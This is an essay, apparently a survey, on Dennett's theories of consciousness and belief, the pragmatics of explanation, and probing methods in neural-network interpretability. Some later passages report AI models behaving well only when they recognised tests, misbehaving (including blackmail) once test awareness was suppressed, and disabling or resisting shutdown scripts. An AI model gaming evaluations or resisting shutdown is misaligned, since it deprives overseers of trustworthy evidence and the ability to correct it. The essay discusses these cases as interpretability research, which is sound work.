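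In the same reply, Dennett and Kinsbourne discuss an experiment by Marc Jeannerod and colleagues, who found that when people start to respond to a stimulus depends on whether they respond by hand or by voice. This would be surprising if the brain decided what had happened in one place. Jeannerod and colleagues took the hand to be responding before consciousness and the voice to be responding to a conscious experience. But correcting a hand movement may need very little reprogramming, while the link between a spoken response and the stimulus is arbitrary. The voice might have been faster if the task had been to imitate a sound. The experiment is good evidence that different probes measure different processes, but it doesn't show when the person became conscious of the stimulus, and Dennett and Kinsbourne think there was no such time to find.

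### Whether a lack of evidence means a lack of fact

Several commentators accused Dennett and Kinsbourne of verificationism, the doctrine that a claim is meaningless, or neither true nor false, if no possible evidence could count for or against it. The charge is serious because a question can have a definite answer even when no evidence shows which answer is correct.

Dennett partly accepts the charge of verificationism. He calls his position "first-person operationalism" because it denies that a person can be conscious of a stimulus without believing that it occurred. He thinks verificationism makes sense for subjective experience even if it is wrong elsewhere. A distant planet can exist without anyone knowing about it, but it is much stranger to suppose that something seemed a certain way to you although neither you nor anyone else could ever find any sign of it. This reply will persuade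 only people who already find such hidden experiences absurd. An Orwellian does not, because on the Orwellian reading people have them every time the illusion works.

Dennett and Kinsbourne's better reply does not rely on the difference being undetectable. They say that they are realists about conscious experiences, which happen in the brain and can be timed as precisely as such events allow, and they draw a comparison with the British Empire. Britain signed the treaty that ended its war with the United States on 24 December 1814, but British forces who did not know about it fought the Battle of New Orleans in January. Historians could find out when each official heard the news and still not identify a single moment when the Empire learned of the peace, because the Empire was nothing more than its officials and institutions. The best answer is a range from late December to mid-January. Better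 archives would not give an exact answer, because the inexactness comes from the kind of thing an empire is.

Dennett argues that the Orwellian and Stalinesque readings differ only over whether the brain's editing came before or after the start of consciousness. This difference is real only if consciousness starts at a moment at least as exact as the time of the editing. If consciousness builds up through many separate processes over several hundred milliseconds, there is no such moment, and choosing one is arbitrary.

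Schwitzgebel (2007), in *Dennett on the "Cartesian Theater"*, objects that very little follows from this. In a real theatre it can also be unclear whether the elephant or the acrobat came on first, because the stage has no sharp edge. Nobody concludes that there are no facts about the show apart from what people say about it. The objection is fair against the sentence on page 138, which is not limited to short intervals. The colour phi argument concerns fractions of a second, so it does not show that there is no fact about whether someone saw the red spot before or after lunch. Dennett and Kinsbourne could answer that a theatre with blurred edges still has a stage, and they have argued that the brain has none. But a blurred stage and no stage have much the same consequence for questions about order, which is that some questions about very short intervals lack answers and most others have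 them.

### Looking for the start of consciousness

The argument from the British Empire assumes that consciousness has no sharp beginning in the brain. The philosopher Andy Clark objected that scientists might still discover one. Dennett and Kinsbourne address this possibility by supposing that some property K distinguishes conscious brain events from unconscious ones. K might be the property of taking part in whatever activity temporarily dominates the cortex. The difference would then be real but a matter of degree, and nothing would determine how long an event must take part to count as conscious.

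Even if K had a sharp beginning, someone would have to explain why it marks the start of *consciousness*. Dennett and Kinsbourne think this is impossible because any effect on memory, speech or action is compatible with both readings. They apply the point to an example from the journal's editor, a sudden and simple thought of a pink elephant. The brain may produce "pink" and "elephant" in different regions at slightly different times and then combine them. The thought feels simple and instantaneous whether "pink" became conscious before or after the brain combined it with "elephant".

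Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, discusses an experiment in which Nikos Logothetis and Jeffrey Schall showed each eye of a monkey a different moving pattern, so that its perception switched between the two. They found neurons whose activity changed with what the monkey indicated that it saw. The philosopher Owen Flanagan took this to be evidence about which brain events are conscious. But the neurons' activity changed much earlier than subjects usually settle on one pattern, and Logothetis and Schall wrote that the activity might be feedback from higher areas. The experiment found activity that correlated well with the monkey's response, but did not show whether it came before, during or after the experience.

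The philosopher Georges Rey proposed that future science might divide the brain's stores of information into conscious and unconscious registers. Dennett concedes that if Rey could give good grounds for that division, inspection could show whether the Orwellian or the Stalinesque account was right. He thinks such grounds will never appear, because the work the conscious registers would have to do is spread over many structures that operate at different times. So his denial that there is a fact about which account is right rests partly on a prediction about the brain. The prediction seems reasonable for events a few hundredths of a second apart, but further research could prove it wrong.

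Rey calls the position "superficialism" because, on this view, there is nothing deeper for science to uncover. Dennett accepts the label for some concepts. He imagines a people who explain tiredness by "fatigues", little things that collect in the limbs, and ask visiting scientists where fatigues go at night. The scientists can explain everything about tired muscles without finding anything that deserves the name. Dennett compares "conscious", as people ordinarily use it, to "fatigues". Rey thinks "conscious" is more like "water", a word people used successfully long before anyone knew what water was made of.

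### Experience and judgement

Ned Block's objection is more fundamental than Rey's. *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?* distinguishes several meanings of "consciousness" and argues that Dennett's claims about each are either untrue or not new. Block is most concerned with phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience such as seeing red or feeling pain. In his commentary on the 1992 article, he suggested that some of the brain's representations of an event might be phenomenally conscious while others are not. That would make either the Orwellian or the Stalinesque reading true.

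Dennett and Kinsbourne ask how anyone would find out which representations those are. Subjects can only say how things seem to them, and the problem arose because both readings explain what subjects say. Watching one's own brain with a perfect scanner would not help, because the watcher would still have to judge what they were experiencing. Block had anticipated this reply. He argued that if experience is more than what people judge about it, assuming that judgements are the only evidence begs the question.

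Dennett recounts that Block once took part in an experiment in which words flashed to the left or right of where he was looking. Block was slower with the words on the left, and they seemed a little blurry. Dennett asked whether they were hard to identify because they seemed blurry, or seemed blurry because they were hard to identify, and Block admitted that he could not tell. Dennett thinks that once we have explained why Block judged the words to be blurry, there is nothing more to explain. Block can reply that he had an experience of blurriness whether or not he knows how it was related to his judgement. The anecdote shows that introspection is a poor guide to causes inside the mind, which Block need not deny, but it does not show that the experience and the judgement are the same thing.

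Most of the disagreement about colour phi depends on whether there is a way things seem to people beyond what they judge and remember. If there is, there may be a fact about whether the still red spot briefly seemed to be there. If not, the question has no remaining content. Dennett denies that there is, and in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* (2000) he restates his view by comparing consciousness to fame. A brain event's wide influence on other processes does not cause a further thing called consciousness, just as being known to many people does not cause a further thing called fame. If he is right, asking for the exact millisecond at which an event became conscious makes as little sense as asking for the exact second at which a singer became famous. Someone who agrees with Block will reject the comparison, and the timing experiments do not give either side a reason to change its view.

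### Beliefs and real patterns

Dennett's account of belief in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) starts from a way of predicting behavior, which is to treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds nothing to what physics already predicts. The strategy works extremely well for people. Dennett stresses that it produces any number of predictions about a person, most of them far better than chance, and that no single success would mean much.

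Are beliefs then real, or just a useful way of talking? In "Real Patterns" (1991) he answers with an example about compression. Imagine a frame of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on. The frame looks like a thick bar code. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but "ten black, ten white, repeat" is much shorter. Now let a random process flip some of the dots. One can still describe the frame as a bar code plus a list of exceptions. If the process flips each dot with probability $p$, the list needs on average at least about

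$$900 \times \left[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]$$

bits.

| Chance of flipping each dot | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved, before the cost of describing the bars |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data piece by piece, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The bar code is therefore real at 25 per cent noise, although many dots don't fit it, and has disappeared at 50 per cent. Beliefs are real in the same way. Saying that someone believes the shop is open captures a regularity in their behaviour that a list of their movements would miss, even though people don't always act as their beliefs suggest.

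This definition allows more than one real pattern in the same data. Suppose one observer describes a noisy frame in 50 bits, gets 10 per cent of the dots wrong, and needs 422 more bits to specify the errors. Another uses a more complicated description of 177 bits, gets only 6 per cent wrong, and needs 295 more bits. Both need 472 bits in total. Dennett thinks the same could happen with a person. Two interpreters might attribute different beliefs to someone and do equally well overall while making their mistakes in different places, and there might be no deeper fact about which beliefs the person really had.

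Dennett accepts that evidence from the brain can show that some reports about experience are wrong. In *Get Real* he imagines a woman called Eve, who says that she suddenly became conscious of not being alone in the house. Scientists who had learned to interpret her brain might find an event at the right time with roughly the content "Who's there?", which would support her report. Or they might find that she was humming contentedly with no sign of alarm, and conclude that she had made up the story afterwards. But Dennett thinks that scientists interpret parts of the brain by the same principles they use for whole people, by asking what content would make sense of what the part does. If two interpretations of the person are equally good, there may also be two equally good interpretations of the parts, and so no deeper fact in the brain to decide between them.

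Dennett admits that people might have turned out to have "belief boxes" in their heads, with a separate entry for each belief that explained what they did. An interpreter could then have checked the entries. But he thinks that nobody has found anything like this, and that brains with quite different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour.

Dennett's most convincing example is a case from the philosopher Saul Kripke, published in 1979. Pierre grows up in France and comes to believe, in French, that *Londres* is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English there, and concludes that London is not pretty, without realising that it is the same city. Does he believe that London is pretty? Dennett says that we already know exactly what state Pierre is in, since Kripke has told us how he got there, but that we cannot list the propositions he believes without running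 into trouble. Dennett thinks the limitation is in the word "believes", which works well for ordinary people in ordinary situations but is not exact enough for this one. Likewise, one can modify a radio tuner until it is either a very bad tuner or no longer a tuner, and an engineer who knows every part of it need not decide which.

The Pierre case shows that a question about what someone believes can lack a yes-or-no answer even when we know everything about how he came to be in his state of mind. It is weaker evidence that there can be rival interpretations of a whole person, because Pierre is confused about one city and everyone who discusses him agrees on nearly everything else he believes.

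## The view that an explanation is right only for a purpose

Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict and control behaviour. Since people want to predict and control different things, two explanations that seem to exclude each other can both be good. Suppose two people describe Dennett's noisy frame equally briefly but get different dots wrong. Someone who cares only about the left half of the frame should use whichever description has fewer errors there.

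### Explanations as answers to questions

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question and points out that the same wording can often express different questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" could mean why Adam and not someone else, why the apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it instead of giving it back to Eve. "He was hungry" answers only the last. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind the "contrast class".

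Researchers who use activation patching or ablation also choose a contrast class whenever they measure a logit difference. In an example with made-up logits, a model completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle", and a researcher ablates two components, A and B, one at a time.

| Run | "Seattle" | "Portland" | "the" | "Seattle" minus "Portland" | "Seattle" minus "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
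| Normal | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Without A | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Without B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Component A raises the scores of both "Seattle" and "Portland", so it helps to explain why the model wrote "Seattle" rather than "the" but not why it wrote "Seattle" rather than "Portland". Component B helps to explain both choices. If one researcher subtracts the score of "the" from that of "Seattle" and another subtracts the score of "Portland", they could disagree about whether A matters for that reason alone.

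Context also determines what kind of factor counts as an answer. If a father asks why the porch light is on, he usually wants to hear that the family is expecting company. If he and his son are rewiring the house, he may want to know whether current is reaching the bulb through the switch. Van Fraassen also borrows an example about a fatal car crash from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. A physician blames haemorrhage, a lawyer the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake, and a town planner the tall shrubs at the bend. The planner holds the brakes fixed and asks what would have happened with shorter shrubs, while the carriage-builder does the reverse. Van Fraassen concludes that in a certain sense these answers cannot be combined, because nobody can hold a factor fixed and vary it at the same time.

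Van Fraassen lets context select only among factors that are relevant according to science. A component whose removal changed no logits would therefore explain neither contrast in the table, whoever was asking. A realist can accept all of this, since it may be true both that better brakes would have prevented the crash and that shorter shrubs would have.

Unlike most realists, van Fraassen thinks that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning roughly that it fits everything observable. In his view, simplicity is a reason to use a theory but not a reason to think it true. He also denies that an all-knowing being would automatically have the complete explanation of an event. It would have the information to answer any why-question, but without particular interests it would have none to answer. Similarly, a printout of every activation in a network contains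 a great deal of information but explains nothing until someone asks a question about it.

### Two formulations of classical mechanics

Philosophers often discuss a case from physics in which two descriptions work equally well. Take a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$. The Lagrangian formulation describes its state by position $q$ and velocity $v$, and the Hamiltonian formulation by position and momentum $p$. Each derives the motion from a single function:

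$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kq^2, \qquad H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}kq^2$$

The Lagrangian rule, $\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial q}$, gives $m\frac{dv}{dt} = -kq$. The Hamiltonian rules, $\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}$ and $\frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$, give $\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{p}{m}$ and $\frac{dp}{dt} = -kq$. Since $p = mv$, both formulations describe the same motion, and a physicist can use whichever makes the problem easier.

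Some philosophers still think one formulation describes the world better. North (2009), in *The "Structure" of Physics*, argues that the two attribute different structure to the space of possible states and so are not equivalent. Hunt, Carcassi and Aidala explain that she prefers the Hamiltonian version because it needs less mathematical structure, while Erik Curiel prefers the Lagrangian version because it isolates constraints that every classical system must obey. A third position is that the two are equivalent, at least for systems like the spring, where each velocity corresponds to exactly one momentum. According to *The Relationship Between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Mechanics*, Thomas Barrett has argued that whether they are equivalent depends on how one defines a theory's structure.

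The spring example supports pragmatism in one respect, because physicists have used both formulations successfully without settling which is more fundamental. But it is a poor example of incompatible explanations, because anyone can translate one formulation into the other, and they conflict only if someone adds a claim about which quantities are basic. Two explanations of a neural network can conflict more seriously, because they may name different components and predict different results when a researcher ablates those components.

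### Pluralism about the parts of a network

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticise the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition" into parts. One of their examples is feature splitting in sparse autoencoders. Depending on the settings, researchers find fewer, broader directions or more numerous, narrower ones, and they have no principled way to choose between the results. Williams and colleagues think there may be no single correct set of directions, though many researchers take the differing results as a sign that they have not yet found the correct one.

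Williams and colleagues draw on explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models of the same thing for different purposes. A biologist can study an ecosystem, an animal, an organ or a cell, and none of these levels is the only real one. Similarly, the best decomposition for controlling a network's outputs might not be the best for detecting deception. They would evaluate a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

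The biological comparison works well for feature splitting if the narrow directions are subdivisions of the broad ones, as cells are parts of organs. It is less helpful when neither of two decompositions subdivides the other. Because Williams and colleagues require causal understanding, they would not accept a decomposition that predicted outputs well but misdescribed what caused them. This makes their pluralism more realist than the view that only prediction and control matter.

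### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

The best-known pragmatists in interpretability are the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In late 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now measures its progress by how well it does on proxy tasks, which use today's models to stand in for a more important future problem. For example, researchers might train a model to have a secret goal and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can discover it.

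Part of the reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it had tried to reduce their approximation error, the gap between the original activations and the autoencoder's version of them. A smaller gap was clearly better, but nobody could say how small it had to be or what a given improvement would make possible. The team learned more by asking whether the autoencoders helped with particular tasks. They were good for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but other methods usually worked better when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

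Google DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero in Anthropic's existing tests, but because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one. The team did not need a detailed account of how the model recognised tests.

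This strategy for choosing research doesn't commit anyone to a theory of truth. Google DeepMind wants proxy tasks partly to check whether an insight is real, and a realist would describe the aim the same way. A realist could also share the pessimism of Neel Nanda, who leads the team. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead because the technical and practical barriers are too great.

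*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, warns that if researchers compare every method with simple methods that ignore a model's internals, the field will keep work that beats those alternatives rather than work that produces understanding. Google DeepMind partly anticipates this concern by counting a successful prediction as a proxy task. For instance, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model comply with requests it would normally decline. That test rewards understanding, provided the prediction would probably have failed if the explanation were wrong.

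### Belief and behaviour

Friedman and Duede's *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) takes a similar approach to the question of what a model believes. Researchers typically look for an internal state that meets a list of conditions for belief, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four. Friedman and Duede consider these methods too fragile to settle the question because other states can meet the same conditions.

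The main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent while preparing a defence, but be unwilling to bet money on it at home. Like a belief, an acceptance can guide behaviour, fit with other acceptances and apply to many subjects. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes separately and observe the effects. Training a probing classifier to predict the labels "true" and "false" does not involve this test.

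Friedman and Duede make a related point about intention. When Claude plans to end a rhyming couplet with one word, another possible rhyme also influences the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as evidence that the model was not committed to its plan as a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a second option open while carrying out a plan. Both readings fit the same internal evidence. Friedman and Duede think that choosing between the readings requires watching the system pursue goals in a richer environment.

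Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start from behaviour and systematically vary the conditions, including the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it retains. They cite a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models about matters such as a ban on single-use plastics and observed whether the models then chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models read documents or argued with one another, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede note that this is useful to know whether or not the models have real beliefs.

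Friedman and Duede are right that a classifier trained on true and false sentences cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. But this may be a fault of the training data more than of internal methods. Researchers could vary the stakes and the evidence while recording activations, and Friedman and Duede say only that current methods are inadequate, not that all internal methods must be. Sonnet 4.5 also illustrates a difficulty with starting from behaviour. It behaved perfectly in the tests, but an intervention on its activations gave a reason to distrust that behaviour. More varied tests might eventually have revealed the problem, but only if the model failed to recognise them as tests.

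### The objection from new situations

Two explanations can agree on every input tested so far and disagree on the next one. In the two-coordinate network, one could say that the output is the first coordinate, the second, or their average, and all three explanations fit ordinary runs. For the activation (1, −1), they predict 1, −1 and 0, and only the first prediction is right. Controlling a network in new situations therefore seems to require the explanation that gets the mechanism right, and success so far may not show which one that is.

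Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could do extremely well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people without admitting it. The Sonnet 4.5 result has the same weakness. Subtracting the vector may have revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Or the vector may have carried something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the misbehaviour directly. Both explanations fit the rise from zero to 8 per cent, but only the first gives a reason to expect similar behaviour outside the tests. Google DeepMind thinks the second explanation is wrong but considers it important to check. Lindsey's team also found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead it to blackmail anyone, so vectors that work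 equally well for one purpose can differ on another. Researchers similarly dispute whether some patches create the effects they seem to reveal.

In another case, Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied. By a pragmatist's standards, this was an excellent explanation. The research group Palisade then found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The explanation may still be right about Gemini, but its success there did not show how well it would apply to other models.

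A pragmatist can reply that new situations only add to the purpose. Someone who wants to predict the two-coordinate network on ordinary runs can use any of the three explanations. Someone who also wants to predict it when the coordinates disagree has a more demanding purpose, and only the first-coordinate explanation serves it. Van Fraassen describes accepting a theory as a commitment and a wager that it will be able to account for new phenomena, which later events may or may not vindicate. Friedman and Duede more cautiously concede that behaviour in one context may not hold in another. They regard the resulting slow progress as an advantage, since researchers shouldn't claim more than they have tested.

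The reply is consistent, but it brings the pragmatist much closer to the realist. If the purpose includes predicting the output for every activation that anyone could put into the network, the only explanations left are those on which the output equals the first coordinate. A realist would choose the same ones. The two would still disagree about whether the explanation succeeds *because* it is true, but this would not affect which experiments they ran or which explanation they used.

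The reply also does not help someone who has to choose an explanation before the new situation arises. A realist would look for the mechanism, expecting it to still operate when the inputs change. Van Fraassen thinks an anti-realist has just as much reason to look. Physicists developed the kinetic theory of gases, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, even though thermodynamics seemed adequate without it. In his view, the search was worthwhile because it produced theories that people had more reason to think would fit the observations, and one can want that without caring whether molecules exist. A pragmatist about neural networks could likewise recommend looking for mechanisms because explanations that still hold under interventions are more likely to hold in other situations.

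There is not much evidence either way on whether explanations carry over to new settings. Google DeepMind expected classifiers built from a few sparse autoencoder directions to do better on unfamiliar data than ordinary classifiers, because people could interpret them. Mostly, they did not. This is a reason not to assume that an explanation will carry over because it is easy to understand. It does not show that knowing the mechanism is useless, since the autoencoders may not have found it.

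### How the view differs from Dennett's

Dennett also cares about prediction, but he uses it to argue about what exists. He thinks the patterns he describes are real whether or not anyone has a use for them, and that there may be no deeper fact to settle which of two equally good interpretations of a person is correct. A pragmatist would choose between the interpretations by asking which predictions matter for the task, and need not decide whether a deeper fact exists.

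The same applies to the activation (1, −1), on which the classifiers disagree. A Dennettian may conclude that there is no fact about which value it represents, whereas a pragmatist can interpret it differently for different purposes and still allow that one of the classifiers may be right.

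## Whether a probing classifier reads the model or learns the property itself

A probing classifier that labels words by part of speech from a language model's activations may be right 97 per cent of the time on new sentences. One explanation is that the model computes parts of speech and uses them to predict words. Another is that the information is present but nothing later in the model uses it. A third is that the activations mostly record which word is at each position, and the high accuracy comes mostly from the classifier having learned from its labelled examples that "dog" is usually a noun and "eat" a verb.

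### Information that the input already contains

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that one natural question about activations has a trivial answer. The question is how much information they contain about a grammatical property $T$. A model computes its activations $h(S)$ from the sentence $S$ alone, so they cannot carry information about $T$ that the sentence lacks. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, one could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence, so they cannot carry less information either. Therefore

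$$I(T; h(S)) = I(T; S)$$

By this measure, "the model encodes parts of speech" means only that a sentence determines the parts of speech of its words. The same claim would be true of a network with random parameters, as long as it represented different sentences differently, or of an encrypted file of the sentences.

A classifier's loss gives only a lower limit on how much information the activations contain about a property, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate classifier available, however complex. They call the choice between reading the model and learning the property a false dichotomy, because a classifier can learn to derive parts of speech from activations only if the activations contain that information.

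This is correct about information, but most researchers want to know what the model has done with its input. Comparing the activations with a simpler representation helps answer that. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Context should matter, since "love" is the subject of "love is blind" and the object of "greed can blind love". In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.23 bits given BERT's activations and to 0.39 given the fastText vectors. BERT's advantage was therefore 0.16 bits, about 4 per cent of the total, and it had an advantage in only five of the eleven languages tested. For grammatical relations between pairs of words, BERT did better in all eleven, but by at most 12 per cent.

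In Turkish, BERT appeared to contain 0.13 bits less information about parts of speech than fastText. But BERT's activations must contain at least as much, because one can recover the word from them, and with it the fastText vector. The measured shortfall must therefore come from classifiers that had too little data to extract all the information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily a classifier can extract a property, but left open how to measure that.

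### Random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to measure how much a classifier can learn by itself. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. No language model learns these labels in training, so a classifier can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label. The paper defines selectivity as the classifier's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

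Hewitt and Liang tested classifiers on ELMo, another language model from 2018. These are the results for parts of speech in its first layer:

| Classifier | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three classifiers had similar accuracy on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 units can memorise almost any set of labels, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo organises grammar. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The linear classifier was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make it easier to tell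 which word is which.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), prompting a language model for the labels reached 74.48 per cent on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. Selectivity ranked it the worst method in the comparison, but another test had ranked it best. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels, since each label depends only on the word and the activations identify the word. So a control task doesn't cleanly separate the classifier's contribution from the model's. It shows how well the classifier could have done by identifying each word and memorising its label.

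Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut that concerns them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes classifiers that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a classifier could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. Classifiers were scored by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. All 50 scored higher than their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. Position alone therefore does not explain their success, but another shortcut might.

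### The cost of reaching a given accuracy

Two classifiers can reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of learning. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference by imagining that Alice must send a list of labels to Bob, who already has the activations. She sends a first block of $t_1$ labels without compression. Both then train the same classifier on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. If there are $K$ possible labels, the total number of bits is

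$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_i \log_2 p_i(\text{correct labels in block } i+1)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability from the classifier trained on the first $i$ blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and encoding the first 100 takes 100 bits. If one classifier then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, each remaining label takes about 0.15 bits and the total is about 237 bits. If another stays at 0.5 until it has seen 500 labels and then jumps to 0.9, the total is about 576 bits. Both classifiers end up equally accurate, but the first found a simple regularity, while the second needed many more examples.

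A classifier given ELMo's context-free word vectors predicted real parts of speech with 93.7 per cent accuracy and random labels with 96.3 per cent. The vectors therefore seemed to encode the random labels better if judged by accuracy. But the description length, the amount of data needed to transmit the labels given the vectors, was 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones. In ELMo's first layer, the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. Voita and Titov repeated the word-vector comparison with ten classifier designs. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, but description length was never shorter for the random labels. Changing the random seed could also reverse the ranking of ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy, but not by description length.

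Description length is therefore the more stable measure, and it partly provides the account of ease of extraction that Pimentel and colleagues asked for. But it still measures ease for one kind of classifier trained in one way. The model's own later layers may be unable to extract a property that such a classifier learns from a few examples.

### Information that nothing uses

Even a property that is easy to find in a network's activations may have no role in the network's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some on sentences in a mixture of tenses and others only on past-tense sentences, where tense cannot help because it never varies. A classifier then predicted the tense of new sentences from each network's activations. For one network design, its accuracy was 82.9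 per cent after mixed training and 82.8 per cent after past-tense training.

Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which other researchers had trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, the two figures fell to about 64 and 63 per cent. Both were still above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and they were nearly the same whether or not the network needed tense for its task.

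They also built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was unrelated to the answer, but a classifier could still detect it from the network's activations well above chance. The classifier did worse on networks with fewer units, even though those networks performed the task equally well. Perhaps training doesn't push a network with spare capacity to discard information that is irrelevant to the task.

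To find out whether a model uses a property, one can remove the property and see what changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) the researchers train a linear classifier, take its weights $w$, and delete that direction from every activation:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In the two-coordinate network, where $h = (z, z)$ and the output is the first coordinate, the result of one deletion depends on the classifier. Deletion using the weights (½, ½) leaves (0, 0) and an output of zero, while the equally accurate weights (0, 1) leave $(z, 0)$ and an unchanged output. Elazar and colleagues avoid this problem by training a new classifier after each deletion and repeating until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. In the two-coordinate network, $h$ would then end at (0, 0) whichever of the two classifiers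 came first.

They applied the method to BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Classifier accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
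| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A classifier identified the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the most common label, yet removing that information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, classifier accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal.

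The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is good, because random deletions did much less damage than deleting part-of-speech information. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker than the fall in accuracy from 94 to 7 per cent suggests. Deleting them removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, which destroys nearly everything, and random deletions were almost as harmful. When Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct relations back as extra input and retrained its final step, accuracy rose only to 73.8 per cent, which they take as a sign that the deletions had removed other information too.

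The finding about phrases comes from tests in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while random deletions lowered it only to 57.3. So phrase boundaries may matter slightly when the task is harder. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged behaviour never proves that information is unused, since the model may hold a second copy or reach the same answer in another way.

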